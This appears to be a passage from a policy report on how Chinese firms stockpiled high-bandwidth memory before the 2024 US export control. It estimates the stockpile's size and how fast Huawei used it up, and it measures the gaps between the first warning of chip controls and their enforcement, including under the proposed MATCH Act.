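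Chinese customers were still buying heavily from abroad in the latest figures. DISCO's sales in China in the final quarter of 2025 were the highest of the eleven quarters in the table above, and Advantest's Chinese sales of memory testers were still growing in the year to March 2026. By late 2026, Chinese suppliers could probably equip an HBM line for TSV etching and much of the polishing. A line without imported bonders and testers would be possible only with lower yields and considerable delay, so a Chinese memory maker would have most reason to buy those machines early.

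## 2025 and 2026: how large the HBM stockpile was and how fast it ran down

CXMT made so little HBM in 2025 that almost every AI chip Huawei finished that year used imported HBM. Chinese firms had bought most of it before the December 2024 export control took effect. How long the stockpile would last depended on how many stacks had reached China, how many of those went to Huawei rather than other chip designers, and how many Huawei ruined while packaging chips.

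### How large the stock was

The best-known figure is the 13 million stacks that Patel and colleagues published in September 2025. They attribute 11.4 million to direct shipments from Samsung and 1.6 million to other suppliers and routes. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million is enough for at most 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, assuming Huawei got every stack and ruined none. The count also seems to cover everything China had acquired, including stacks already inside finished chips when the control began. More than half of it depends on the doubtful claim about Samsung's last-minute shipments, although Samsung's revenue was high enough to make the total possible.

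CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, cites industry sources who said Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of the production it expected, but who gave no quantity. Most of the HBM came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies.

Converting a year's supply into a number of HBM stacks requires a guess at Huawei's production plans. Patel and colleagues put its 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, which would contain about 5.8 million stacks. CSIS heard that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, and at that rate Huawei would have used about 7.8 million stacks to produce that many chips. A Huawei stock of either 8 million or 10 million stacks would therefore fit what the sources said.

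Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks, so its estimate does not confirm that number. It assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei, which is about the company's share of Chinese AI computing output, and that 80 percent of packages work. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks would then be enough for about 1 million 910Cs, or 2 million of the smaller 910B, which has four stacks. This matches Epoch AI's range of 1 to 2 million chips for the stockpile.

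### Samsung and SK Hynix memory inside the 910C

Physical evidence came in October 2025 from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify who made their components. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm examined several samples of the 910C, concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies, and found HBM2E memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A repost of the article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts came from different samples.

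The SK Hynix memory supports Patel and colleagues' view that Samsung was not the only source, but a handful of chips is too small a sample to show how much each company supplied.

Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the United States tightened its controls in 2020, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that SK Hynix said so again in 2026. These statements can be true even though the companies' memory ended up in Huawei's chips, because other Chinese customers could legally buy HBM until the end of 2024 and pass it on.

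A teardown identifies a component's maker and generation, but not when the component entered China. The same problem came up when TechInsights found TSMC dies in the older 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* noted that TSMC might have shipped them before September 2020, when it began to need a license to supply Huawei.

GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips’* interprets the 910C findings as a sign that Huawei was using stockpiled parts. That is the most likely explanation, because Chinese firms mainly bought HBM2E before the control, whereas Epoch AI assumes that the memory smuggled in 2025 was HBM3 or HBM3E. The memory's generation does not prove this, however, since smugglers could also have brought in HBM2E.

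### The stock of TSMC dies

Huawei could use memory only if it also had logic dies, one for each 910B and two for each 910C. Epoch AI values the wafers that Huawei illicitly obtained from TSMC at roughly $500 million and names Sophgo as the go-between.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. SMIC would have needed the entire output of its 7-nanometer line for six months to make 2 million good dies, and for nine months to make 2.9 million. That line was processing about 20,000 wafers a month, and CSIS calculates that each wafer held about 80 Ascend dies, of which roughly 16 were fully functional.

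Using all 2.9 million dies would take 11.6 million stacks of memory, slightly more than the 10.4 million Huawei was presumed to have. SMIC could replace the dies much sooner than CXMT could replace the memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months but did not expect this to hold Huawei back, because SMIC would have enough capacity by then.

### The rundown through 2025

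Huawei's chip output gives a rough idea of how fast it used the memory. If the 507,000 Ascends of 2024 are all counted as 910Bs, with four stacks each, they contained about 2.0 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 chips for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which have eight stacks each. If the others were 910Bs, that year's chips would contain about 5.8 million stacks (152,000 × 4 + 653,000 × 8).

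Subtracting the two years' total of 7.9 million stacks from 13 million leaves 5.1 million, enough for another 640,000 910Cs. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Their output figures support that date only if one also subtracts packaging losses and the stacks that went to other buyers, such as Baidu.

The table shows how much those deductions matter. The last row uses Epoch AI's output figures and the others use Patel and colleagues'.

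| Huawei's share of the 13 million | Packages that fail | Stacks used by end of 2025 (million) | Stacks left (million) | 910Cs Huawei could still make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 7.9 | 5.1 | 640,000 |
| 80% | none | 7.9 | 2.5 | 320,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 9.8 | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| 80% | 25% | 10.5 | none | none |
| 80% | 20% | 7.6 | 2.8 | 280,000 |

At the loss rate CSIS heard about, Huawei would have run out of stockpiled HBM almost exactly at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected the stock to last into 2026 mainly because it subtracted fewer chips, about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs.

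Epoch AI's subtraction covers only late 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts total output in 2025 at 800,000 chips, so about 190,000 of the 910Bs were probably made that year and only 110,000 in 2024. The subtraction omits nearly 400,000 of the chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024. That would be correct if all 13 million stacks had arrived in the last few months of 2024, as Epoch AI states in a note. But Chinese firms had been buying more HBM since early 2024, so some of those stacks had probably already gone into the omitted chips, and Epoch AI's remainder of 280,000 chips is probably too high.

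Another report suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining stockpile could be too low. According to Particle.news, citing Bloomberg, Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, half of what Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues estimate. If Epoch AI's calculation used 300,000 instead of 610,000, Huawei would have entered 2026 with enough memory for 590,000 more 910Cs, almost exactly its reported target. The match may be a coincidence, but Huawei is unlikely to have planned to make 600,000 chips without some idea of where it would get the memory.

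Smuggled memory makes the count even less certain. Epoch AI estimated the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly uncertain and speculative." In its model, Huawei used this memory for some of its 2025 chips, which raised the number of 910Cs that the remaining older stock could supply in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

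Assuming the same shares and losses, 150,000 chips correspond to about 30 million gigabytes entering China, the capacity of 1.9 million HBM2E stacks. Adding this to the 13 million could count some of the same memory twice, since Patel and colleagues include other "methods of shipment" in their total and describe deliveries that continued after the ban.

At the 2025 pace of about 51,000 910Cs a month, memory for 280,000 chips would last until mid-June 2026, and memory for 430,000 until mid-September. Huawei could have made the stock last longer by producing fewer 910Cs each month once it had a newer chip to sell.

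### Signs of shortage in 2026

Huawei had prepared for a shortage by splitting its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions with the same logic dies and different memory. The 950PR, which was in mass production in the first quarter, probably has slower memory of a kind CXMT could already supply in volume. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. A chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches, and slow memory limits it less. Huawei kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers and was not due until the fourth quarter.

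Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale. They predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs, which do not use HBM. The forecast was about right for chips with HBM, but Patel and colleagues underestimated how many chips Huawei would make without it.

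Prices also suggest that HBM had become scarce. According to Stan, a broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. That is at least ten times the long-term contract price. Huawei has asked some customers to find memory themselves, and has told some that a later flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 because of memory costs.

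The end of the stockpile is only one possible reason for these prices, because memory of every kind became expensive during the same period. Wang and colleagues report that the average price at CXMT, which sold almost no HBM, rose by 63, 68 and 57 percent in three successive quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling overall. The $4,000 figure also comes from one unnamed dealer.

Huawei could be short of HBM3E and still have a large stock of HBM2E, because the older memory is too slow for the 950DT. That chip has room for only four stacks and needs about 1 terabyte per second from each, more than twice what an HBM2E stack can deliver. If Huawei did have HBM2E left, it would probably keep making the 910C, a 2025 chip, until the memory ran out, since customers facing a chip shortage will probably accept an older chip. Most of the HBM2E was probably gone by December 2026, but nobody outside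 the companies involved has confirmed it.

### CXMT's slow replacement of imported HBM

The end of the stockpile mattered because CXMT could not make HBM in large quantities by early 2026. Wang and colleagues estimated in June that only about 35 percent of CXMT's DRAM dies for HBM3 were good, and that losses in stacking reduced its usable output to about 25 percent of its potential.

CXMT also had little financial reason to make HBM. An ordinary DRAM wafer gave it more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, at a much better margin. In the first quarter of 2026, its operating margin was about 70 percent. Its prospectus for a stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expected CXMT to shift more wafers to HBM over time, because the Chinese government wants the country to make its own AI chips.

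They also thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. On October 28, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) quoted two people who said that as little as 20 percent of the HBM3E was usable. Popa puts the figure at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and writes that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. The August output was therefore probably samples.

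At those yields, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of working memory, if both get the same number of dies from a wafer. One of the sources added that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. But the yields are about as good as the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues had estimated for HBM3, which is easier to make, so CXMT may be doing slightly better than they expected.

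EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported in early December that limited production was under way and that Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, had received samples in October. Two weeks earlier, Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, had found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own name without disclosing who makes it. That memory could come from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker such as XMC, or imported parts, which makes it even harder to tell how much of the old stock is left.

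Epoch AI had expected CXMT and XMC to supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 950DTs. It assumed the chips would be the smaller, 96-gigabyte version, because CXMT was more likely to produce stacks of eight dies than stacks of twelve. That would be about 23 million gigabytes, roughly a quarter of what Huawei put into its 2025 chips. If Downing is right, even this estimate was too high. Turning a blank memory wafer into a finished package takes about five months, so a late improvement at CXMT could add little to Huawei's 2026 output.

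### Whether the stockpile defeated the control

CSIS is the harshest critic of how the United States introduced the control. Because the plan leaked months in advance, CSIS compares the government to one that debates whether to launch a surprise attack and compromises by attacking without the surprise. It calls the result "an egregious failure with strategic consequences."

The output figures for 2025 support that criticism. Huawei increased its Ascend output by more than half in the first year of the ban, from 507,000 to about 800,000. In Epoch AI's model, smuggled memory would have been enough for the equivalent of about 150,000 910Cs in 2025, and CXMT contributed almost nothing. The stockpile supplied the other four-fifths of Huawei's HBM.

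Huawei could make about a million 910C chips from its 10.4 million stacks. According to CSIS, a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100 when running a finished model, though it is a poor chip for training. For running models, those chips would equal about 620,000 H100s. Nvidia reportedly sold about 1 million of its weaker H20 chips in China in 2024, so the stockpile was comparable to a year of legal imports.

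Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the controls worked. They estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The estimate for 2025 is plausible because Huawei had the logic dies.

The 5 million figure is much less convincing as an estimate of how many chips Huawei would have made without the ban. Making that many would take 40 million HBM stacks, which is three times as many as China had obtained, or six to eleven months of Samsung's entire HBM output at its late-2024 rate. All three HBM makers were short of supply in 2026, and older controls already prevented them from selling directly to Huawei. Huawei would surely have made more chips if its suppliers had been free to sell HBM to China, but probably far fewer than 5 million.

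*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also argues that the controls are holding Huawei back. The paper compares Huawei's product plans with Nvidia's and finds Huawei falling further behind. Epoch AI likewise expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the HBM control in particular, because Huawei's chips would trail Nvidia's even with unlimited memory. SMIC cannot make transistors as small as TSMC's, mainly because of older controls on chipmaking tools.

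A fairer test is to compare how many chips with HBM Huawei could make before and after the stock ran low. The table is based on Epoch AI's estimates and on the assumption that the 2025 chips other than 910Cs were 910Bs.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Chips with HBM | 800,000 | 750,000 |
| Chips with Chinese-made HBM | almost none | 240,000 |
| Memory bandwidth of all chips (million TB/s) | 2.3 | 3.9 |
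| Memory bandwidth of chips with HBM (million TB/s) | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Total output nearly doubles, but the number of chips with HBM falls slightly, while Chinese demand for AI chips was growing fast. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese-made HBM, the number with HBM falls by more than a third, to 510,000. Most of those 510,000 use the last of the stockpile, after which Huawei can get HBM only from CXMT, XMC and smugglers.

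These figures suggest that stockpiling delayed the ban's effect rather than preventing it. The ban had little visible effect on Huawei's output for a year, then began to limit it during 2026. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* similarly finds that the controls are having an impact despite significant gaps. If Chinese firms had not been able to stockpile, the 2026 shortage would have come in early 2025, when CXMT was even less able to supply HBM.

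The delay still helped Huawei. Without the stockpile, the company would have had perhaps a fifth of the HBM it used in 2025. The stockpile let it keep supplying customers until the first quarter of 2026, when the 950PR went into mass production and half of its planned output no longer needed HBM.

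## How long the gap between signal and enforcement lasts

Chinese firms had months of warning before the HBM ban, which let them build a stockpile that delayed the ban's effect by roughly a year. Most of the large chip controls since 2022 have come with similar warning, with five to nine months between the first public report and the date exporters had to comply.

The length of the gap depends on which day counts as the first warning. A workable rule is to count from the first official statement, or the first news report citing people with direct knowledge, that identifies both the government preparing the control and the kind of product it would restrict. Commerce Secretary Raimondo's general remark in March 2024 does not qualify, because a buyer could not have known from it what to order. A report of early-stage talks qualifies even if officials had decided nothing, since a cautious buyer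 would act on it.

### The dates

| Control | Signal | Text public | Compliance | Days, signal to text | Days, text to compliance | Whole gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, tools | Sep 12, 2022 | Oct 7, 2022 | Oct 7, 2022 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Japan, tools | Dec 12, 2022 | May 23, 2023 | Jul 23, 2023 | 162 | 61 | 223 |
| Netherlands, tools | Dec 12, 2022 | Jun 30, 2023 | Sep 1, 2023 | 200 | 63 | 263 |
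| US, tools | Mar 10, 2023 | Oct 17, 2023 | Nov 17, 2023 | 221 | 31 | 252 |
| US, HBM | Jun 11, 2024 | Dec 2, 2024 | Dec 31, 2024 | 174 | 29 | 203 |
| US, tools | Jul 17, 2024 | Dec 2, 2024 | Dec 31, 2024 | 138 | 29 | 167 |
| Netherlands, older immersion machines | unclear | Sep 6, 2024 | Sep 7, 2024 | – | 1 | – |
| Netherlands, measuring and inspection tools | unclear | Jan 15, 2025 | Apr 1, 2025 | – | 76 | – |
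| US, letter to Nvidia on the H20 chip | Jan 29, 2025 | Apr 15, 2025 | Apr 9, 2025 | 76 | −6 | 70 |

The signals are all press reports. In September 2022 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department would turn letters it had sent to three American toolmakers into a general rule. In December 2022 Bloomberg reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the American controls, and in March 2023 it reported that Washington was preparing tighter limits on tools. In July 2024 it reported that the United States was considering applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to allied toolmakers, and in January 2025 that officials were discussing limits on Nvidia's H20.

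The gaps could reasonably be measured from other dates. Japan and the Netherlands reached their final deal with the United States in late January 2023, and starting there would shorten both of their gaps by 46 days. Japan also released a draft of its list on March 31, 2023, so buyers could read most of the terms 114 days before they took effect, rather than 61. Japan released a draft of a later addition, which covered items such as electron microscopes for inspecting chips, in April 2024, and the rule became binding that September.

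Counting from the date a U.S. rule appeared in the Federal Register understates how much notice companies had. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it issued its first rule on October 7, 2022, but the Federal Register printed it on October 13. Using the later date makes it look as if the tool controls took effect six days before anyone could read them. For the October 2023 rule, it shortens the notice from 31 days to 23. The 2022 rule took effect in stages. The limits on tools applied immediately, those on Americans working for advanced Chinese factories after five days, and those on AI chips after 14 days.

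The 263-day figure understates the Dutch gap for some machines. ASML held licenses that let it keep shipping its newly restricted immersion models to China until the end of 2023, which makes the gap 384 days for customers who could get a delivery slot. The Dutch government shortened it for a few buyers by partly revoking a license covering the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which ASML announced on January 1, 2024.

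In the five cases with both a signal and a notice period, 73 to 88 percent of the gap between signal and enforcement had passed by the day the government released the rule. Removing the HBM control's 29-day notice period in December, which complaints about the control tend to focus on, would still have left a gap of 174 days.

### Possible starting points for the HBM gap

| Starting point | Date | Days to December 31, 2024 |
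|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms begin buying more | early 2024 (taken as January 1) | 365 |
| First report of talks on HBM | June 11 | 203 |
| Report naming HBM2 and later generations | July 31 | 153 |
| Rule released | December 2 | 29 |

The starting date for the gap should be based on what buyers could know at the time. A gap of a year would fit the claim that Chinese firms saw the control coming long before the press did, but it relies on using the purchases themselves to date the warning. That method counts every purchase in the period as a reaction to the control, including those that Huawei needed for the chips it was making in 2024.

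Of the two press dates, July 31 is better for judging when HBM2E buyers had a specific reason to hurry, and June 11 is better for judging when a careful buyer could have begun stockpiling. The 50 days between them matter because HBM takes at least 182 days to make. Manufacturers could have finished new stacks by the deadline only if they started the wafers within three weeks of the June report, so it was already too late to start any by the time of the July report.

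### What slows a control and what speeds it up

The Commerce Department writes most US chip controls but has to agree on them with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Much of the work is in setting narrow technical limits. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it tries to restrict advanced chipmaking without much damage to ordinary trade, and that such targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. A ban on etching machines above a certain speed and precision, for example, is harder to write than a ban on all of them, because officials have to agree on the numbers and each toolmaker has a reason to argue for different ones.

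Negotiation with allies takes longer still, and the United States has tried it both after and before issuing its own controls. In 2022 it acted first and asked Japan and the Netherlands to follow. American toolmakers got almost no warning, but the Japanese control began 289 days after the American one and the Dutch control 329 days after it, both well over the six months that Patel and colleagues give as the usual allied delay. In 2024 the United States negotiated first, so the allies' position was largely settled when the rule came out, but months of talks leaked to the press.

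The HBM control was probably delayed by being in the same package as the tool controls. The talks with Japan and the Netherlands were about tools, and neither country makes HBM. Bloomberg had reported that a memory rule could come as soon as late August. A separate rule that took effect on August 31 would have applied to Samsung four months earlier, before the fourth-quarter surge. South Korea would still have had to accept or tolerate it, which might also have taken time.

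The gap also includes any notice period under national rulemaking procedures. Japan consulted the public on its draft and then left two months between the final text and the compliance date. The Netherlands also allowed two months. American law lets the Commerce Department skip both the consultation and the notice period, and its published tool and HBM rules have given between zero and 31 days' notice. American toolmakers lobbied through much of 2024, but nobody can say how many days this added, because US agencies were also negotiating with each other and with allies at the time.

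US officials can impose controls most quickly by privately sending a single company a letter saying that it now needs a license for certain products. The requirement can start the same day. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, more than a month before the general rule. In October 2023, officials used another letter to speed up a rule that was already public. The new limits on AI chips were due to start on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that they applied to its products immediately, which cut the company's notice from 31 days to six.

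The April 2025 letter took effect for Nvidia on April 9, six days before the public learned of it, so customers could not rush in orders after reading its terms. But Bloomberg's report had appeared 70 days before April 9, and Chinese customers could have used that time to buy.

Letters suit a market with few sellers, and HBM has three. But they probably would not have been enough in 2024, because a letter can require a license only for goods that US law already covers. For most Chinese buyers, US law covered Korean HBM only under the new rule. Letters could have removed the 29-day gap after the rule was published, but the rule would still have been needed.

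Washington can also put a general rule into effect the day it is issued, as it did on September 29, 2025, when it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended that rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

### Why governments give notice anyway

Sudden controls leave sellers with goods they made for customers they can no longer supply. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and parts it had committed to buy, and the US government then allowed sales again that summer. That experience gives a company reason to design American technology out of its products, or to build less stock for any market that might close.

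Rules written in a hurry also contain mistakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security spent months preparing its October 2023 rules, but it had to issue corrections and clarifications in April 2024 and was still working through public comments on them that December. Exporters who cannot tell what a rule covers may also stop lawful sales, including sales to factories in allied countries.

Another argument for the gap is that Japan and the Netherlands are more likely to write matching controls if Washington consults them, which means more people know in advance. A surprise might keep a few months' worth of goods out of China but lose the United States an ally's cooperation for years. This is a good argument for consulting allies before a tool control, since without matching controls Chinese buyers can go to another seller. It is a weaker argument for the 29-day gap after the HBM rule, because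 the consultations had already ended.

If Samsung shipped about 2.2 million stacks in those 29 days, it took in roughly $290 million to $390 million at the estimated contract prices, and China got enough memory for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Even if the true number was half that, the gap seems to have been a bad deal for the United States, whose strategic position suffered while Samsung got the revenue.

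### Why a longer gap does not always mean a larger stockpile

A buyer with a year's warning cannot stockpile goods that nobody can make in a year. In the simplest case, the number of units a seller can deliver beyond normal trade is

spare stock + diverted output × gap + extra output × (gap − production time)

where both kinds of output are measured in units per day, and the last term is zero if the gap is shorter than the production time. "Diverted output" means goods already in production for someone else, or for no one yet, that the seller can send to the stockpiling buyer.

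A hypothetical memory maker has 1 million spare stacks. It can divert 10,000 a day. It can also expand production by 20,000 a day, but new wafers take 182 days to become stacks.

| Gap (days) | Spare stock (million) | Diverted (million) | Newly made (million) | Total (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1.0 | 0.3 | none | 1.3 |
| 153 | 1.0 | 1.5 | none | 2.5 |
| 203 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 365 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 8.3 |

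The stockpile grows quickly in the first 29 days because the goods are already in stock. It then grows slowly until the gap exceeds the production time, after which it grows three times as fast. Governments therefore gain most from keeping the gap either close to zero or shorter than the production time. Cutting this seller's gap from 203 days to 153 would shrink the stockpile by about 0.9 million stacks, while cutting it from 365 to 203 would shrink it by 4.9 million.

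A buyer may run out of money before enforcement begins. At $150 a stack, a buyer with $500 million could afford 3.3 million stacks and would reach that limit in about 200 days, so a longer gap would not let it buy more. Cash probably did not limit Chinese purchases of HBM. The 13 million stacks in Patel and colleagues' estimate would have cost around $2 billion, about a twentieth of what China spent on imported chipmaking tools in 2023.

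Tools are different because toolmakers build most large machines to order. Some of the machines that reached China in 2023 had been ordered in 2021 and 2022. If a machine takes a year to build and deliver, the Dutch case is the only one in the table of controls where a customer could order it after the signal and receive it before the compliance date, and only because the licenses ran to the end of 2023.

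A gap of six or eight months therefore affects who receives machines already on order, and when. Customers with existing orders ask for earlier delivery, or pay for machines that were meant for someone else. Tokyo Electron's shipments to China moved forward in this way in late 2024. Tool buyers also have to guess what governments will do a year or more ahead. Chinese chipmakers had been doing so since the ZTE ban of 2018, so the gap between a given press report and the rule may have hardly mattered to them.

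Samsung could deliver HBM to a Chinese buyer within days if it had the memory in storage, but would need more than six months if it had to make it. How much a buyer can stockpile at short notice therefore depends on whether the seller has been making more than it can sell. In 2024 Samsung had plenty of capacity and was struggling to win Nvidia's business. If Washington had given the same 203 days' warning in 2026, when all three manufacturers were short of supply, Chinese firms would probably have got far less.

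How much a buyer gains from early warning also depends on how long the goods keep. Finished memory lasts for years in dry storage, although newer chips may not be able to use it. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, usually expires within about a year, so stockpiling it cannot protect a factory for long, however early the warning. Software subscriptions run out on a fixed date.

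### The rush before wildlife bans

Researchers have measured this kind of advance buying in the wildlife trade, where the records are much better. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, allows international commercial trade in Appendix II species with a permit and bans nearly all of it for Appendix I species. Governments must propose moving a species between the appendices at least 150 days before the treaty's members meet, and a decision takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Traders therefore get at least 240 days' public notice.

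*Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan et al., Nature, 2007) examined 46 species that moved to CITES Appendix I between 1980 and 2003. The wait between proposal and ban lasted 240 to 420 days. Recorded legal trade rose by about 135 percent on average before the ban. If trade stayed at that level for the whole wait, dealers bought an extra 0.9 to 1.6 years' worth of normal volume.

Unlike anything available for HBM, the study has an official proposal date for each species, so there is no need to choose between press reports to date the signal. The treaty's permit records also cover the trade before and after that date. With 46 cases, a coincidence in one market matters less. But governments propose bans for species whose trade is already growing dangerously, so some of the 135 percent increase would have happened without any proposal. The same problem applies to the Chinese purchases,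 because Chinese AI companies already needed more memory every month when Washington was considering limits on it.

The effect in the HBM market seems to have been larger. Huawei put about 2 million stacks into its 2024 chips, and by the end of that year China had acquired perhaps 13 million. Even if the true figure were 8 million, the surplus would equal several years of use at Huawei's 2024 rate, although the company was planning to use much more. Memory is easier to stockpile than live animals, which need feeding and are limited to what trappers catch. A chip company can keep a million stacks in a warehouse with little upkeep, and the factory supplying them had spare capacity.

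Buyers can also turn to a product that the ban leaves out. *Trading Animal Lives*, a review of wildlife trade policy, warns that protecting one species can push demand onto similar ones. It describes how suppliers of pangolin scales turned to African species as Asian ones grew scarce, though overhunting caused that shift rather than a ban. Chinese orders similarly moved from ASML's restricted immersion machines to the older NXT:1980i. The Dutch government restricted that model too in September 2024, with one day's notice. The American rule that first singled it out for advanced factories had taken effect 295 days earlier.

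### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress now want to set a deadline for allies. On April 2, 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes the aim as keeping adversaries from buying from the United States or its partners the "chokepoint" tools they cannot build themselves. The main targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography firms Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

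According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States has until now adopted stricter controls first and given the two allies time to catch up. ChinaTalk says the MATCH Act would give them 150 days to match American controls on tools and servicing, after which Washington would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to restrict their companies' machines itself.

The deadline has since varied. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewrite offered to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, allows 240 days, as does the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to attach the act to the annual defense bill. In late November, however, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) still gave the figure as 150 days.

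The June version works as follows:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, US agencies identify the chokepoint tools and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and start asking allies to restrict both.
2. By day 240, the agencies either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has equivalent controls or list the countries that do not.
3. If they cannot certify all of them, the Commerce Department extends US controls to tools from the countries on the list. It can claim authority over the machines directly or restrict the American parts inside them.
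4. At the same time, it sends letters to the heads of the affected toolmakers explaining what they may no longer sell.

The Commerce Secretary could extend the 240 days once, by up to 60 days. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that the extension serves national security despite the risk that buyers will use it to "further stockpile" tools, and report on steps taken to prevent stockpiling. The April text also required the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy to agree, but the June text drops that requirement. The agencies would not have to take or report any steps against stockpiling during the first 240 days, when most of the buying would presumably happen.

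A 240-day limit would improve on the allied delays of 289 and 329 days after the first American rule. But the limit runs from enactment, and Chinese buyers have known about the bill since April 2. If it became law on December 31, 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on May 30, 2027, 423 days after the announcement. A 240-day deadline would fall on August 28, after 513 days, and the extension could make it 573. Each of these gaps is longer than any in the table, including the Dutch one with its extra licenses, and long enough for a customer to order many kinds of tool after the signal and receive them before the deadline.

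Buyers would also know what to order, because the bill gives examples of likely targets, including deep-ultraviolet light sources, electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer in place) and certain lasers and optics. The agencies would finish their own list up to 150 days before the deadline. The June text would let the agencies keep some later reports confidential and put parts of the first one in a classified annex, but they would have to discuss the contents with several governments.

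The bill's servicing requirement is the provision most likely to reduce the value of a stockpile. It would require a license to service covered equipment at the listed factories, including machines delivered years earlier. A Chinese chipmaker can stockpile immersion machines and spare parts before a ban, but it would have trouble keeping the machines running without ASML's engineers. Memory needs no servicing, so the requirement would not reduce the value of stockpiled memory, and the bill's list of chokepoint goods covers only equipment and components.

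In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether any of this would become law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's defense bill would include the act, and by late November Congress was negotiating over it. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of China chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

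European governments object that the bill takes over decisions that belong to them. Five of them backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said at the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls do not leak. ASML's sales to restricted Chinese firms rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, so the second claim is hard to accept unless he meant only that the sales were legal under Dutch rules.

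The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the act passes, the Netherlands will ask the US administration not to enforce it, Stan reports. If Washington agreed, Chinese firms would have had well over a year to buy ahead of a control that was never enforced. Similarly, the American rule of January 2025 gave exporters until May 15 to comply, but the Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would drop the rule, after buyers had had four months to prepare.

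## What stockpiles mean for a treaty's baseline declarations

Most of the large US and allied chip controls since 2022 gave Chinese firms five to nine months to buy ahead. An international AI agreement would probably give every party longer, because governments often negotiate arms control treaties for years, and buyers would know early that this one would count AI hardware. The main protection would be the baseline declaration, each party's first statement of what it holds, which inspectors use to check later changes.

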